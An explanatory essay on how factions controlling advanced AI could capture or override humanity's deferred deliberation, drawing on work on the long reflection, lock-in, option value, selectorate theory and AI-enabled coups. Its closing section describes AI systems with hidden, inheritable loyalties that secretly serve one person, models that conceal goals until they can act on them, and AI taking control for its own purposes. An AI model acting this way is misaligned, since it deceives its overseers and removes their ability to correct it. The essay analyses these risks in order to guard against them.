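# Capture of the deliberating body by factions controlling advanced AI

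## Deferring big decisions to human deliberation, and how that can be captured

Some philosophers and AI researchers propose that humanity should defer its largest moral and political choices, leaving them open until it understands them better. These choices include whether to settle other star systems, whether to redesign the human body, and how to divide resources far larger than today's. In the meantime, AI systems would supply labour, science and advice, but people would make the final decisions.

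The *deliberating body* is the set of people whose considered judgment is meant to settle a deferred choice. It might be an assembly of a thousand, or most of humanity arguing for centuries without ever meeting. A *faction* is a group with its own aims that holds power others lack, such as a company's leadership, a government or a ruling circle. *Capture* occurs when a faction controls who belongs to the deliberating body, or the terms on which it works, so that the result follows the faction's wishes. The *convener* is the party that calls a deliberation, sets its rules and receives its result. A convener can be neutral, but problems arise when it is a faction or answers to one.

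### The plan

The philosopher William MacAskill described the plan in two podcast interviews in 2018, which MichaelA collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). MacAskill wanted to "punt" the question of where society ought to be heading. He thought humanity should first solve what he called the control problem, so that AI systems can safely run an economy under human direction, before taking up the question of what is right. Even then, AI systems would act as advisers, doing moral philosophy, putting arguments to people and perhaps creating new moral experiences for them to learn from, while people judged. MacAskill allowed that AI might gradually take over the judging, over a very long time. But he thought it reckless to tell a clever AI to work out what is right and then do it, although he has some sympathy for the view that moral questions have correct answers.

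This plan leaves big decisions to people, but an AI system that reliably does what its operators ask will do so whoever the operators are. Solving the control problem therefore doesn't settle who deliberates, and it gives a powerful tool to any operator who wants to make that choice alone.

### The long reflection

MacAskill calls the period of waiting and thinking the *long reflection*. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made it the middle stage of a three-stage strategy in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity first reaches "existential security", a state in which it has lowered the risk of extinction or permanent ruin and can keep it low. It then reflects, and finally acts on its conclusions.

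MacAskill set demanding conditions. Extinction risk has to be close to zero, and technology and knowledge of the world have to be far beyond today's. Society should have settled as little as possible in advance, including which method of moral reasoning to use. He would start from improvements that almost every moral view welcomes, such as higher intelligence, more empathy and more time. He hoped that people with different starting values would converge on the same moral views after enough good reflection. If they did not, he would accept a compromise in which different parts of civilisation pursued different values.

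MacAskill suggested that the reflection might take ten billion people 10,000 years, and in the other interview perhaps a million years. Ord, as quoted by MichaelA, guessed that it would take centuries or more and compared it to the Renaissance. Ordinary life and most progress would continue throughout. Ord asks only that humanity be confident enough in the broad direction before each bold and irreversible step. The economist Robin Hanson attacked the idea in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). Ord replies that critics such as Hanson imagine a ban on all new technology, which neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed.

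Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, reports that some thinkers in the field now take seriously a much shorter reflection, of weeks or months, because AI would compress the intellectual work. Torges doubts this, arguing that AI can speed up learning but that people's values change at a human pace. A shorter reflection also makes it matter more who is included at the start. People whom a convener leaves out would have almost no chance to force their way in over six weeks, whereas they or their descendants would have many chances over 10,000 years.

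### Viatopia

In January 2026, MacAskill proposed a broader idea, which he calls *viatopia*, in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain.) He defines a viatopia as a society that has not yet reached one of the best possible futures, and may not know what such a future looks like, but is well placed to get there. He compares it to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but can see that a good education will keep options open.

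MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians aim for an ideal end state, but their ideals have tended to look dreadful to later generations. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problem, then the next. He thinks this approach gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together and somebody has to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

His precise definition uses expected value, the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. He lists conditions likely to get a society there, including material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and open options. He also wants collective deliberation in which better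 arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. The long reflection is one of several possible viatopias.

### Who would take part

Neither philosopher has said who would belong to the deliberating body. MacAskill's figure of ten billion seems to include everyone. But when a commenter asked how to get everyone to work on moral philosophy, MichaelA guessed that MacAskill meant either the interested part of a larger population or people who helped indirectly, such as by keeping the economy running.

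Ord came closest to an answer in an interview with Andy Fitch about *The Precipice*. He described a public conversation that people could join if they wished, while others got on with their own projects. Participants would discuss whether humanity wants one unified future or a variety of them, and whether civilisations on different planets need a constitution to keep them from destroying one another. Letting anyone join doesn't settle how the conversation would lead to a decision, because somebody still has to judge when it has gone on long enough and what it concluded.

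In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said the outcome of the process should be something that people in a thousand years would still agree with, not the result of a political battle settled by present levels of power. That effectively rules out capture, but Ord proposed no mechanism for ensuring it, and he has since explained that he does not want a formal one. He was replying to an objection by Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, who argued in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) that humans lack much more than time to think. In the comments on that post, Ord largely agreed, but he pointed out that philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved human morality over three thousand years with no formal structure, and he worried that a formal one could trap the process.

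This argument has some merit, because an informal conversation has no seats for a faction to rig. But for most of those three thousand years, no group could make its own answer permanent for the whole world, and an informal conversation has little protection against a group that can.

Such a group might well exist before the reflection begins. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker points out that ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government, or a single dominant state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Keeping people from ending the reflection early, say by racing to claim other stars, might take authoritarian institutions. Stocker concludes that the long reflection is impossible. It seems safer to conclude only that the effort to make the world secure enough for reflection could create the faction that captures the reflection. MichaelA, answering a similar worry,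 thought that a humanity that had got that far would probably have found decent ways to restrain lone actors. That may be right, but the restraint could also come from one actor gaining control over the others.

The viatopia essay has the same gap. MacAskill wants better arguments to win but doesn't specify who does the arguing, and a reader, David Mathers, commented that the essay contained nothing about concentrated power or wealth. Under the formal definition, even a society ruled by a small circle would qualify if its prospects were good enough, although MacAskill notes that on some moral views a future that began with a dictator's seizure of power could never count as near-best. In an earlier description, quoted in *why viatopia is important*, he does ask for a society where many moral points of view can flourish.

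In the interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill treats how widely power is spread, and who holds it, as key open questions for any viatopia. His candidates for holding power include AI systems and future generations. He compares the task to the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process and left outcomes open. The comparison is awkward on the question of who holds power, because the delegates were all free men and many of them owned slaves.

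### Lock-in

A captured deliberation would matter much less if the next generation could simply hold another. The danger is *lock-in*, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain possible. The definition that MacAskill prefers, which he reports in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), comes from Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if two things hold:

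- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after it, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, because far fewer possibilities still have a non-trivial probability.

The definition doesn't require that change be impossible. MacAskill likes it partly for that reason, since it covers rulers who could change their minds at any time but never will. It also has no exact threshold, because "notable" and "significantly" are matters of degree.

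The three researchers define *global value lock-in* in the same way. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. The definition covers only the values of powerful actors, so billions of people could go on reflecting freely, and even come to agree, after a faction had locked in the world's values.

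Past rulers died and could not fix the values of their successors. Forethought describes how a faction could make its choice last by using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. A dominant power gives an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, along with the means to do so, and stores copies of it in many places. As later versions learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they still hold to the founding goal.

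### Three forms of capture

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the ways a faction can get the decision it wants. Two governments and a rocket company form a consortium that controls every launch site on Earth and the AI systems that fly the ships. The consortium wants settlers to own whatever star systems they reach first, and it calls a world assembly of 1,000 members to decide the matter. Suppose that after a fair discussion, 60 percent of humanity would choose to wait a century before anyone leaves, and 40 percent would back the consortium.

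**Exclusion.** The consortium gives seats only to countries that have signed its space treaty, which hold half the world's people. First-come ownership has 60 percent support in those countries and 20 percent in the rest. The assembly votes 600 to 400 in favour, whereas a representative assembly would have voted 600 to 400 against. The consortium bribed nobody and told no lies, and an observer who watched only the debates would find nothing wrong.

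Excluding people from a deliberating body becomes capture when a faction controls who is left out and gets its way as a result. Not all exclusion is capture, since every assembly leaves out the unborn. Ord, speaking to Fitch, suggested official representatives for them.

**Inclusion on the faction's terms.** This time the consortium draws the members fairly from the whole world, and 600 of them would prefer to wait. But the consortium wrote the ballot, and it left out the option to wait. Members can accept first-come ownership with some safety rules, or they can reject it, in which case the launches go ahead with no rules at all. The consortium therefore chose the *default outcome*, which is what happens if a body rejects a proposal or fails to decide. Most of the 600 vote yes because launches without rules look worse to them. The proposal passes by 900 to 100, and the consortium can cite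 a larger majority than it would have won by excluding people.

**The faction can also ignore a free decision.** Suppose the assembly now writes its own ballot, hires its own advisers, and votes 600 to 400 to wait a century. The consortium launches its ships anyway, and nobody can recall them. This stretches the word "capture", since the faction didn't interfere with the verdict. It belongs here because the faction still gets the outcome it wants, and whether a body's verdicts are binding is one of the terms on which it works. A consortium could do this less openly by adopting the recommendations it already liked and commissioning further study of the rest.

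Each form of capture needs a different remedy. Fair selection of members addresses exclusion but doesn't change the ballot. Control over its own agenda frees the assembly from the consortium's terms, but the consortium still owns the ships. A faction blocked from one form of capture can try another, so a safeguard against only one may give little protection.

### Honest error and control by AI

A deliberation can also end badly with no faction involved. Suppose a free and representative assembly makes an honest error by voting for first-come ownership, and two centuries later the settlers are at war over their borders. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord drew a similar distinction. If humanity continues down a bad path but stays free to turn back, he calls that a failure to achieve its potential. If a few people live well while oppressing the rest, and technology makes the arrangement permanent,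 he calls it an existential catastrophe. His distinction does not quite match the one between error and capture, because a free body can also make an irreversible mistake, and settling the galaxy may be one.

Dai worries mostly about honest error, because people are bad at philosophy, do not realise how bad they are, and treat morality partly as a contest for status. Broadening the deliberating body's membership would do little to correct flaws that nearly everyone shares. But Dai's main hope is that moral progress will continue as long as nobody gains the power to derail it permanently, and capturing the body would be one way to gain that power.

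The other failure to distinguish from capture is control passing to AI itself. This could happen against everyone's wishes, as when the ships' AI systems stop obeying the consortium and settle the galaxy for their own purposes, or it could happen by choice. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should hand ultimate control of its future to an all-powerful AI, and cites an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports it. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, rejected the idea in late November 2026, and the alignment researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak have also come out against it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi complains that most AI companies and their leaders have no worked-out alternative and talk vaguely of doing something democratic later.

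Keeping AI from taking control would not by itself secure a good future. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill argues that human-directed futures probably differ enormously in value depending on which humans direct them. Handing control to an AI does not always prevent capture either. If a consortium trains an AI on its own values and then announces that a wise and neutral machine will decide who owns the stars, the consortium has chosen the answer even though the AI is in charge.

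## Why waiting is worth less when the powerful choose who decides

The case for deferring a big decision rests on *option value*, the benefit of being able to choose later, after learning more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that people today may not know which outcomes are most valuable, so it is worth a great deal to preserve humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it.

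Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), illustrate the argument with space settlement. Nobody today knows whether spreading to other planets would produce mostly happy lives or mostly suffering, but later generations may. If they find it would be bad, they can stay on Earth, whereas if humanity dies out, nobody will have the choice. The same reasoning applies to any decision that is hard to undo, because waiting keeps both options open.

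MacAskill's long reflection relies on the same reasoning. But he admitted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the pull of good moral arguments on people's beliefs is "a weak force, unfortunately". Such a force would need a long time to have much effect, and a faction could easily overpower it.

### What the later deciders need

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that leaving a choice to later people is wise only if those people do better than the present generation in at least one respect: their values, their understanding of what settling space would be like, or their willingness and ability to act on a moral conclusion. The last is easy to overlook. Settlement might be very profitable, and a single group launching ships could undo everyone else's restraint. To hold back in practice, later people would have to meet a fairly high standard in all three respects, so a little moral progress might achieve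 nothing.

People who could meet that standard would probably have settled space in a fairly decent way anyway. Most of the expected harm lies in futures where indifferent or malicious agents, such as AI systems with the wrong goals, are in charge, and those agents wouldn't use the option to stop. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with made-up numbers for the value of settling space. They assume a 50% chance that careful thought would show that preventing harm matters far more than creating good, and a 50% chance that good rather than indifferent actors will control the future.

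| | Indifferent actors in control | Good actors in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm matters most | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can choose to stay at home |
| Creating good matters too | −5 | 100 |

The option to stay at home changes the value of one case from −10 to 0 and leaves the −100 unchanged, so the average of the four cases rises from −3.75 to −1.25. In a separate model, where the value of the future had a 90 percent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the two researchers estimated that the option was worth 0.07. They still conclude, mostly on other grounds, that preventing extinction is good.

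In *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* (2023), a forum writer called Winston argues more bluntly that the inhabitants of a dystopia are very unlikely to be able or willing to think carefully and agree to stop, because if they were, their society probably wouldn't be a dystopia.

Winston quotes Lukas Gloor's *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, which takes the standpoint of moral views that prioritize making bad outcomes less likely. Gloor objects to the idea that people can safely leave such views for later generations to consider, because if careful, altruistic and open-minded people end up in control, they will already have averted most bad futures. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never get control.

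Gloor concedes that option value raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", though not overwhelmingly. Even after long and careful reflection, there would be some harm left to prevent, and later people will know things about the world that could change which risks look worst. Rozendal, in the thesis *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future* (2019), describes option value as neither clearly positive nor big. The invented table fits Gloor's position better, since it shows a small but real gain.

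### From extinction to human factions

All of these writers were discussing extinction, and many of the bad decision-makers they had in mind were not human. Only some of their reasoning applies just as well to a company's leadership or a government.

The central step of the argument carries over from the extinction case. When a consortium controls every launch site on Earth, waiting a century to decide who owns the stars is useful only if someone outside the consortium can still say no at the end. If the consortium picks the voters, another century of science will mainly help it get what it already wanted. The link between bad control and missing options may even be tighter here, because a faction that seizes power has a reason to remove other people's options.

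Gloor points out that progress in making AI systems share their creators' values doesn't help if the creators are unethical or philosophically incompetent. The people in power might follow an ideology based on hatred of some out-group, or favour a distorted libertarianism that gives everyone, including sadists, astronomical resources to use as they like.

The worry about coordination mostly doesn't apply when one faction dominates Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz fear that later people will agree to stay at home but fail to restrain one defector. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Winston also quotes, adds that civilisations around distant stars might be too far apart to coordinate at all. A dominant faction on Earth could ground every ship but has no wish to.

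The alternative to waiting is also different. In the extinction argument, the alternative is that everyone dies and nobody is left to choose anything. If a decision isn't deferred, somebody makes it now, and the result might be tolerable. Anyone who recommends waiting therefore has to show that it would lead to something better than that result.

It is also harder to say how bad a captured future would be. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that agents with values unlike ours would more likely be indifferent to what we care about than opposed to it, because there are so many things they could want. Human rulers' values vary less, and they share many of them with the people they rule, such as a love of comfort and of their children. But humans can also be vengeful, and one reader of Winston's post worried that even thoughtful people might endorse harsh retribution or punish unorthodox beliefs.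 A captured future could be much better than one run by an indifferent machine, but it could also be worse.

The last and most important difference is the kind of option value involved. Brauner and Grosse-Holz analyse only the option to refrain from settling space for moral reasons, which they think is very unlikely to have negative value. In a footnote, they accept that option value in the broader sense can be negative if the later choosers have bad values or poorer judgment. Capture involves this broader sense. The faction may be the one to decide a question that is left open, so waiting can do more harm than good.

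None of this counts against keeping options open in general, though another reader fairly complained that Winston's title would give people that impression. The argument applies only to options that depend on bad rulers choosing to use them, not to those that people preserve by keeping such rulers from taking control.

### How likely must a free body be?

A simple model shows how much the risk of capture matters. Let *q* be the chance that the later deliberating body is free of capture. Let *F* be the value of the result if the body is free, and *C* the value if a faction has captured it. *N* is the value of deciding now, and *k* is the cost of waiting. On average, waiting is worth

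*qF* + (1 − *q*)*C* − *k*

and it beats deciding now when that sum is greater than *N*. Provided that *F* is greater than *C*, this means that deferral wins when

*q* > (*N* + *k* − *C*) / (*F* − *C*).

Suppose that a free later body would produce a result worth 100, a captured one 10, and a decision today 40, and that the delay itself would subtract 5. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones. Waiting is then better only if the chance of a free body is above 35/90, or about 0.39. With no risk of capture, waiting would be worth 95. If the chance of a free body is only 0.3, waiting is worth 32, and it would be better to decide today, despite how little is known now.

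The threshold depends heavily on how bad capture would be. With the other numbers unchanged:

| Value if captured (*C*) | Chance of a free body needed for waiting to win |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.45 |
| −100 | 0.73 |
| −1,000 | 0.95 |

In the top row, a captured body does as well as people would do by deciding today, so waiting only has to make up for what is lost through delay. At values above 45, waiting is better even if capture is certain. This is possible because a captured body might still choose well. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine somebody who cares only about one thing, *X*, leaving a decision to people who care equally about *X*, *Y* and *Z*. If those people know vastly more, the result could contain more *X* than the first person would have managed alone. In the bottom row, the faction is cruel, and even a one-in-ten chance of capture makes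 waiting worse than deciding today.

People will also disagree about *F*. One commenter on Winston's post did not trust humanity to choose as the commenter would, and compared the long reflection to a society of paperclip maximisers (imaginary AI systems that want only to make paperclips) pausing to consider whether the paperclips should be green or blue. If somebody values the verdict of a free humanity at 60 instead of 100, the threshold rises from 0.39 to 0.70. If they value it below 45, no chance of freedom would be high enough to justify waiting.

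The cost of waiting depends on what people postpone. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes superintelligence-guided medicine that could restore clogged arteries and ailing joints to a youthful condition. People would die if that medicine were delayed, and a waiting cost of 30 would push the threshold to 0.67. But a world could have the medicine and still postpone deciding who owns other star systems, and for that delay a waiting cost of 5 may be too high.

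### If a faction would decide today

The value of 40 for deciding now assumes that the people deciding today are ignorant but reasonably free, and they may not be. If a faction is the only body able to settle the question now, a decision today is worth no more than a captured decision later. *N* then falls to 10 and the threshold to 5/90, or about 0.06, so even a slim chance of a free body later would justify waiting. If there is an even chance that a faction would control today's decision, *N* is 25 and the threshold is 0.22.

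So the danger of capture doesn't give a government or company a good reason to settle things at once, before somebody worse can. Unfortunately, a faction is likely to think it does, because it sees a future it controls as *F* and a future its rival controls as *C*. Two rival governments could each put honest estimates into the formula and conclude that they should move first.

A faction strong enough to decide now would probably also be strong enough to capture a later body, so a low *N* tends to come with a low *q*. But at a threshold of 0.06, *q* could fall a long way before the answer changed. The bigger, practical difficulty is that the party that would have to agree to wait has the most to gain by refusing.

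### How waiting changes the odds

The model so far treats *q* as fixed, but *q* depends on how long people wait and what happens in the meantime. If a free society has a 1 percent chance of capture each year and never recovers once captured, the chance that it is still free falls below 0.39 after 94 years. For a reflection of 10,000 years to stay above that threshold, the yearly risk would have to be under about 1 in 10,600, even if the losses from waiting never grew, and no government has a record close to that. A six-week reflection would carry almost none of this risk, but it would begin and end with the existing distribution of power.

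The assumption that captured societies never recover is pessimistic and disputed. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* sets out the view that people could stabilise many features of society for millions or even trillions of years. Robin Hanson doubts this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he observes that firms, clubs, cities and nations often change their values despite being roughly immortal, and that software rots even though it is immortal. If he is right, some captures would end, later generations would get another try, and *C* would be higher than it looks. However, a power with advanced AI might be able to check its successors against a perfect stored copy of its founder, which no city or firm has ever been able to do.

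Waiting might also make a free body more likely. In its appendix, Forethought's research note *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* estimates that the future is worth about 30 to 50 percent more if AGI arrives at a medium date than if it arrives early, and 55 to 90 percent more than if it arrives late. An early arrival looks worse mainly because of the risk of extreme power concentration, since a small group with powerful AI might no longer need other people's cooperation. A late arrival looks worse mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence.

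Forethought calls the note rough and has limited confidence in its methods. The note is also about when AGI arrives, not when a deferred moral choice is made. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that *q* simply rises or falls with time. A short delay could let other groups catch up with a leading company, and a long one could let a worse group overtake it.

The quality of a free body's judgment could also change. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a deliberate attempt to find what could go wrong with the plan, raises the concern that restricting physical progress might damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. In the model, that would lower *F* even if no faction captured the body.

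What people do during the wait may matter more than how long it lasts. In the example, safeguards that raised the chance of a free body from 0.3 to 0.5 would raise the value of waiting from 32 to 50, making it better than deciding now instead of worse. Winston similarly recommends putting some effort into improving the futures in which humanity survives, but opposes increasing the risk of extinction.

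### The power needed to make everyone wait

Hanson had called the long reflection a "spectacularly bad idea" in 2021, and his reasons bear directly on *q*. He observes that many small local choices ordinarily move together and, within a few decades, add up to broad changes that are extremely hard to reverse, even if reversal is possible in principle. Hanson argues that preventing such change for centuries would take global coordination far stronger and more intrusive than preventing nuclear war or pandemics requires, and that this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

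Hanson then describes how the wait could become permanent. People would grow used to a static world of moral discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going, perhaps forever. His worry is that the regime would outlive its purpose, and he doesn't argue in this passage that the world government would choose the deliberators or dictate their conclusions.

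Hanson came closer to that a year later, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. MacAskill had acknowledged a "lock-in paradox", meaning that humanity may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replied that central powers strong enough to promote a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, risk producing the domination MacAskill fears. He thought more deliberation would probably do no harm, but he objected to the power needed to make room for it. Stocker had raised a related difficulty in 2020: whether to create a world government is one of the choices the reflection ought to settle.

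In the online discussion of Hanson's 2021 post, some critics thought the alternatives to a long reflection were worse. One commenter preferred even a bleak regime of endless discussion to AI destroying humanity, or to economic pressure reshaping minds until no present values survive. Hanson disagreed, saying he would prefer an unconstrained "age of em", his term for a future economy of competing brain emulations, to an eternal long reflection. The dispute is therefore partly about what a good future looks like, and no estimate of *q* would resolve that part.

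Others questioned how much force the wait would need. They pointed out that most of human history was very static by modern standards, and that many political movements aim to slow change. This shows that people can live with little change, but it is weaker evidence on whether they would give up a technology that a neighbour was about to use.

The most useful reply was that a reflection could permit many changes that are hard to reverse and prevent only those that are irreversible in principle. That would take much less power than freezing society, and it is close to what Ord says he meant all along. A critic answered that, with enough effort, perhaps anything short of extinction could be reversed, so somebody still has to decide which changes count as irreversible. That is a small power compared with running a world government, but a faction would want it because whoever holds it decides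 which projects can go ahead before the deliberating body has met.

Another commenter suggested that governments agree to a decades-long moratorium on the most transformative AI, while work on poverty and disease continued at a slower pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, has since offered a blueprint for a slowdown by the United States and China. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he discusses how the plan would deal with concentration of power and loss of control of AI. Such a slowdown would need much less authority than Hanson's world government, but somebody would still have to inspect the data centres, and a government that directed the inspectors could quietly exempt its own.

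## How advanced AI frees rulers from needing other people

A government that exempts its own data centres from inspection can keep doing so until somebody makes it stop. In the past, people outside the ruling circle could sometimes make rulers stop, even without a legal say, because rulers needed them to fight, work, pay taxes and carry out orders. Advanced AI might eventually do all of these things. A faction that wanted to pick the members of a deliberating body, or ignore its verdict, would then have much less to fear from the people it left out.

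### Why rulers shared power

States that needed armies and money had to bargain with the people who could supply them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) follows the sociologist Charles Tilly in tracing much of modern government to that need. A state that wants motivated soldiers and skilled workers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse an order or join a coup. The paper suggests that this everyday dependence may have done more than elections to keep states roughly in line with what people want.

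Being useful to a ruler doesn't guarantee anyone a say, though. King Leopold II of Belgium, who ran the Congo as a private possession in the late nineteenth century, needed Congolese workers and got them by force. He could not do without the Force Publique, the armed men who coerced them.

### Selectorate theory

Selectorate theory, developed by political scientists, is built on the difference between people whose work a ruler uses and people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues outlined it in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001) and published the full version in 2003. They assume that rulers want above all to stay in office, and they classify governments by the size of two groups.

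The *selectorate* is everyone who has a chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate that chose his successor was 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult belonged to the selectorate, but the winning coalition was the Republican Guard and Saddam's clan. In a large democracy, the winning coalition contains millions of voters.

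A ruler can spend money on private goods, such as bribes and rigged contracts, which benefit only the ruler's coalition of supporters, or on public goods, such as courts and clinics, which benefit everyone. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend, and clinics built with it would be worth $500 to each resident. A coalition of 100 generals would prefer cash, since each would get $10 million, but a coalition of 10 million voters would get only $100 each and would prefer the clinics. The preference switches when the coalition reaches 2 million people, because each member's share of the cash is then $500. On this theory, even rulers who are no kinder than others govern better when their coalitions are large.

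A rival can promise coalition members a fortune on the first day of a new regime but can't guarantee them a place in it afterwards. If a ruler needs 100 supporters and can draw them from 10 million people, anyone who defects is easy to replace and may lose everything, so supporters stay loyal even to a ruler who governs badly.

Rulers who care only about staying in power would therefore choose a small coalition and a large selectorate, and the usual way to get both is a rigged election in which everybody can vote. Wide membership in a deliberating body is thus weak evidence of shared power, because a faction could invite all of humanity to take part and still depend on nobody outside its own circle.

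The theory has trouble explaining why coalitions ever grow, since rulers prefer them small. When a moderator raised this at a Harvard talk (Growth Lab's *#DevTalks*, 2022), Bueno de Mesquita replied that a ruler who expects a mass uprising may do better by bringing more people into the coalition. His example was Jerry Rawlings, the military ruler of Ghana who allowed competitive elections. Rulers have this reason to expand their coalitions only if an uprising could succeed.

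### The evidence from oil states

Some rulers already depend little on taxpayers. A *rentier state* gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, so its ruler can keep taxes low, spend freely on the public and buy the army's loyalty. If people have a say in government because rulers depend on them, citizens of rentier states should have less say.

Researchers have argued for decades over whether oil wealth helps authoritarian regimes survive. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reported robust evidence that petroleum makes these regimes last longer. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, had objected that most studies compared oil-rich countries with other countries, which differ from them in many lasting ways besides oil. When they instead followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, the effect disappeared.

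Michael Ross and Jørgen Andersen then re-examined the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found a pronounced effect from about 1980. During the 1970s, many governments had taken control of oil income that foreign companies used to keep. This fits the theory well, because oil can free rulers from depending on taxpayers only if the rulers get the money.

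A later study, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), examined 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. That count alone is weak evidence, because democracy was spreading in much of the world during part of this period, but democracy scores also rose relative to the general trend among the 36 countries. The rise was about 9 percentage points over 15 years, and about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue started to fall a year after the peak, while protests and electoral competition increased.

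The three researchers are cautious about causation because other events might have coincided with the peaks, and some scholars attribute the whole pattern to the particular history of the Middle East and North Africa. The evidence supports the moderate claim that rulers who need their people's money less tend to give them somewhat less say. A change of 9 or 13 points on a 100-point scale is much smaller than the gap between a dictatorship and a democracy.

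Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the comparison to AI in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They cite work by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries with similar resource income per person, both ruled by long-serving autocrats. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

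One reader of the series complained that Norway and the Congo, another of its pairs, differ in too many ways to show what good institutions achieve. The pair of Oman and Equatorial Guinea has a milder version of the same problem. If Eibl and Hertog are right, however, AI could do what oil never did and let a ruler put down a revolt without hiring human soldiers.

### Soldiers and officials

Kulveit and colleagues explain that human security forces restrain a government in two ways. The forces as a whole can overthrow a ruler who harms the people they come from, or stand aside while others do, and individual soldiers and police officers can refuse particular orders. Automated forces might do neither, and AI surveillance could let a state break up protests before they grow.

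AI could also make repression cheaper. *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance* (Bueno De Mesquita and Smith, 2010) describes two ways for a ruler to reduce the threat of revolution. The ruler can appease people with more public goods, or restrict the free assembly, free press and government transparency that help them organise. These restrictions probably make a population less inventive and productive, which reduces the revenue of a ruler who relies on taxes. A ruler whose income came from machines could ignore most of that loss.

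Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the most direct consequence of rulers no longer needing other people in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyber offence, and that can control robots. They identify three risk factors.

The first is an AI workforce loyal to a leader. In one of their scenarios, an army buys AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority if the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances. This can happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots.

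AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the public while serving one person. The main danger is that these loyalties could spread from one generation of AI to the next. A company head who had replaced the human researchers with obedient AI could have it make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would then help design later ones, including some that the armed forces would eventually use. Small-scale experiments have already shown that AI models can conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it.

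The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. A few executives or officials could have the equivalent of millions of expert advisers and engineers, with no human staff who might leak their plans. Exclusive access would also worsen the other two risks, because outsiders with weaker AI would struggle to detect a hidden loyalty.

In selectorate theory's terms, all three reduce the number of people whose support a ruler needs. After taking power, the new ruler could even replace the allies who helped. Those allies therefore have a strong reason to refuse while the plotters still need them. Supporters of an ordinary coup expect years of rewards, but these allies can't rely on such a promise from a ruler who will soon have no use for them. Their ability to refuse protects against a coup only until machines can do their work.

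Existing law should help too. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and it expects pressure to make them follow the law, especially in the military. An army of machines that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than human soldiers, whom a ruler can frighten or bribe. But legal instructions can still be dangerous, and a popular president might push through AI systems with minimal legal checks and pressure the courts into allowing it. Those systems might already have replaced the officials most likely to object.

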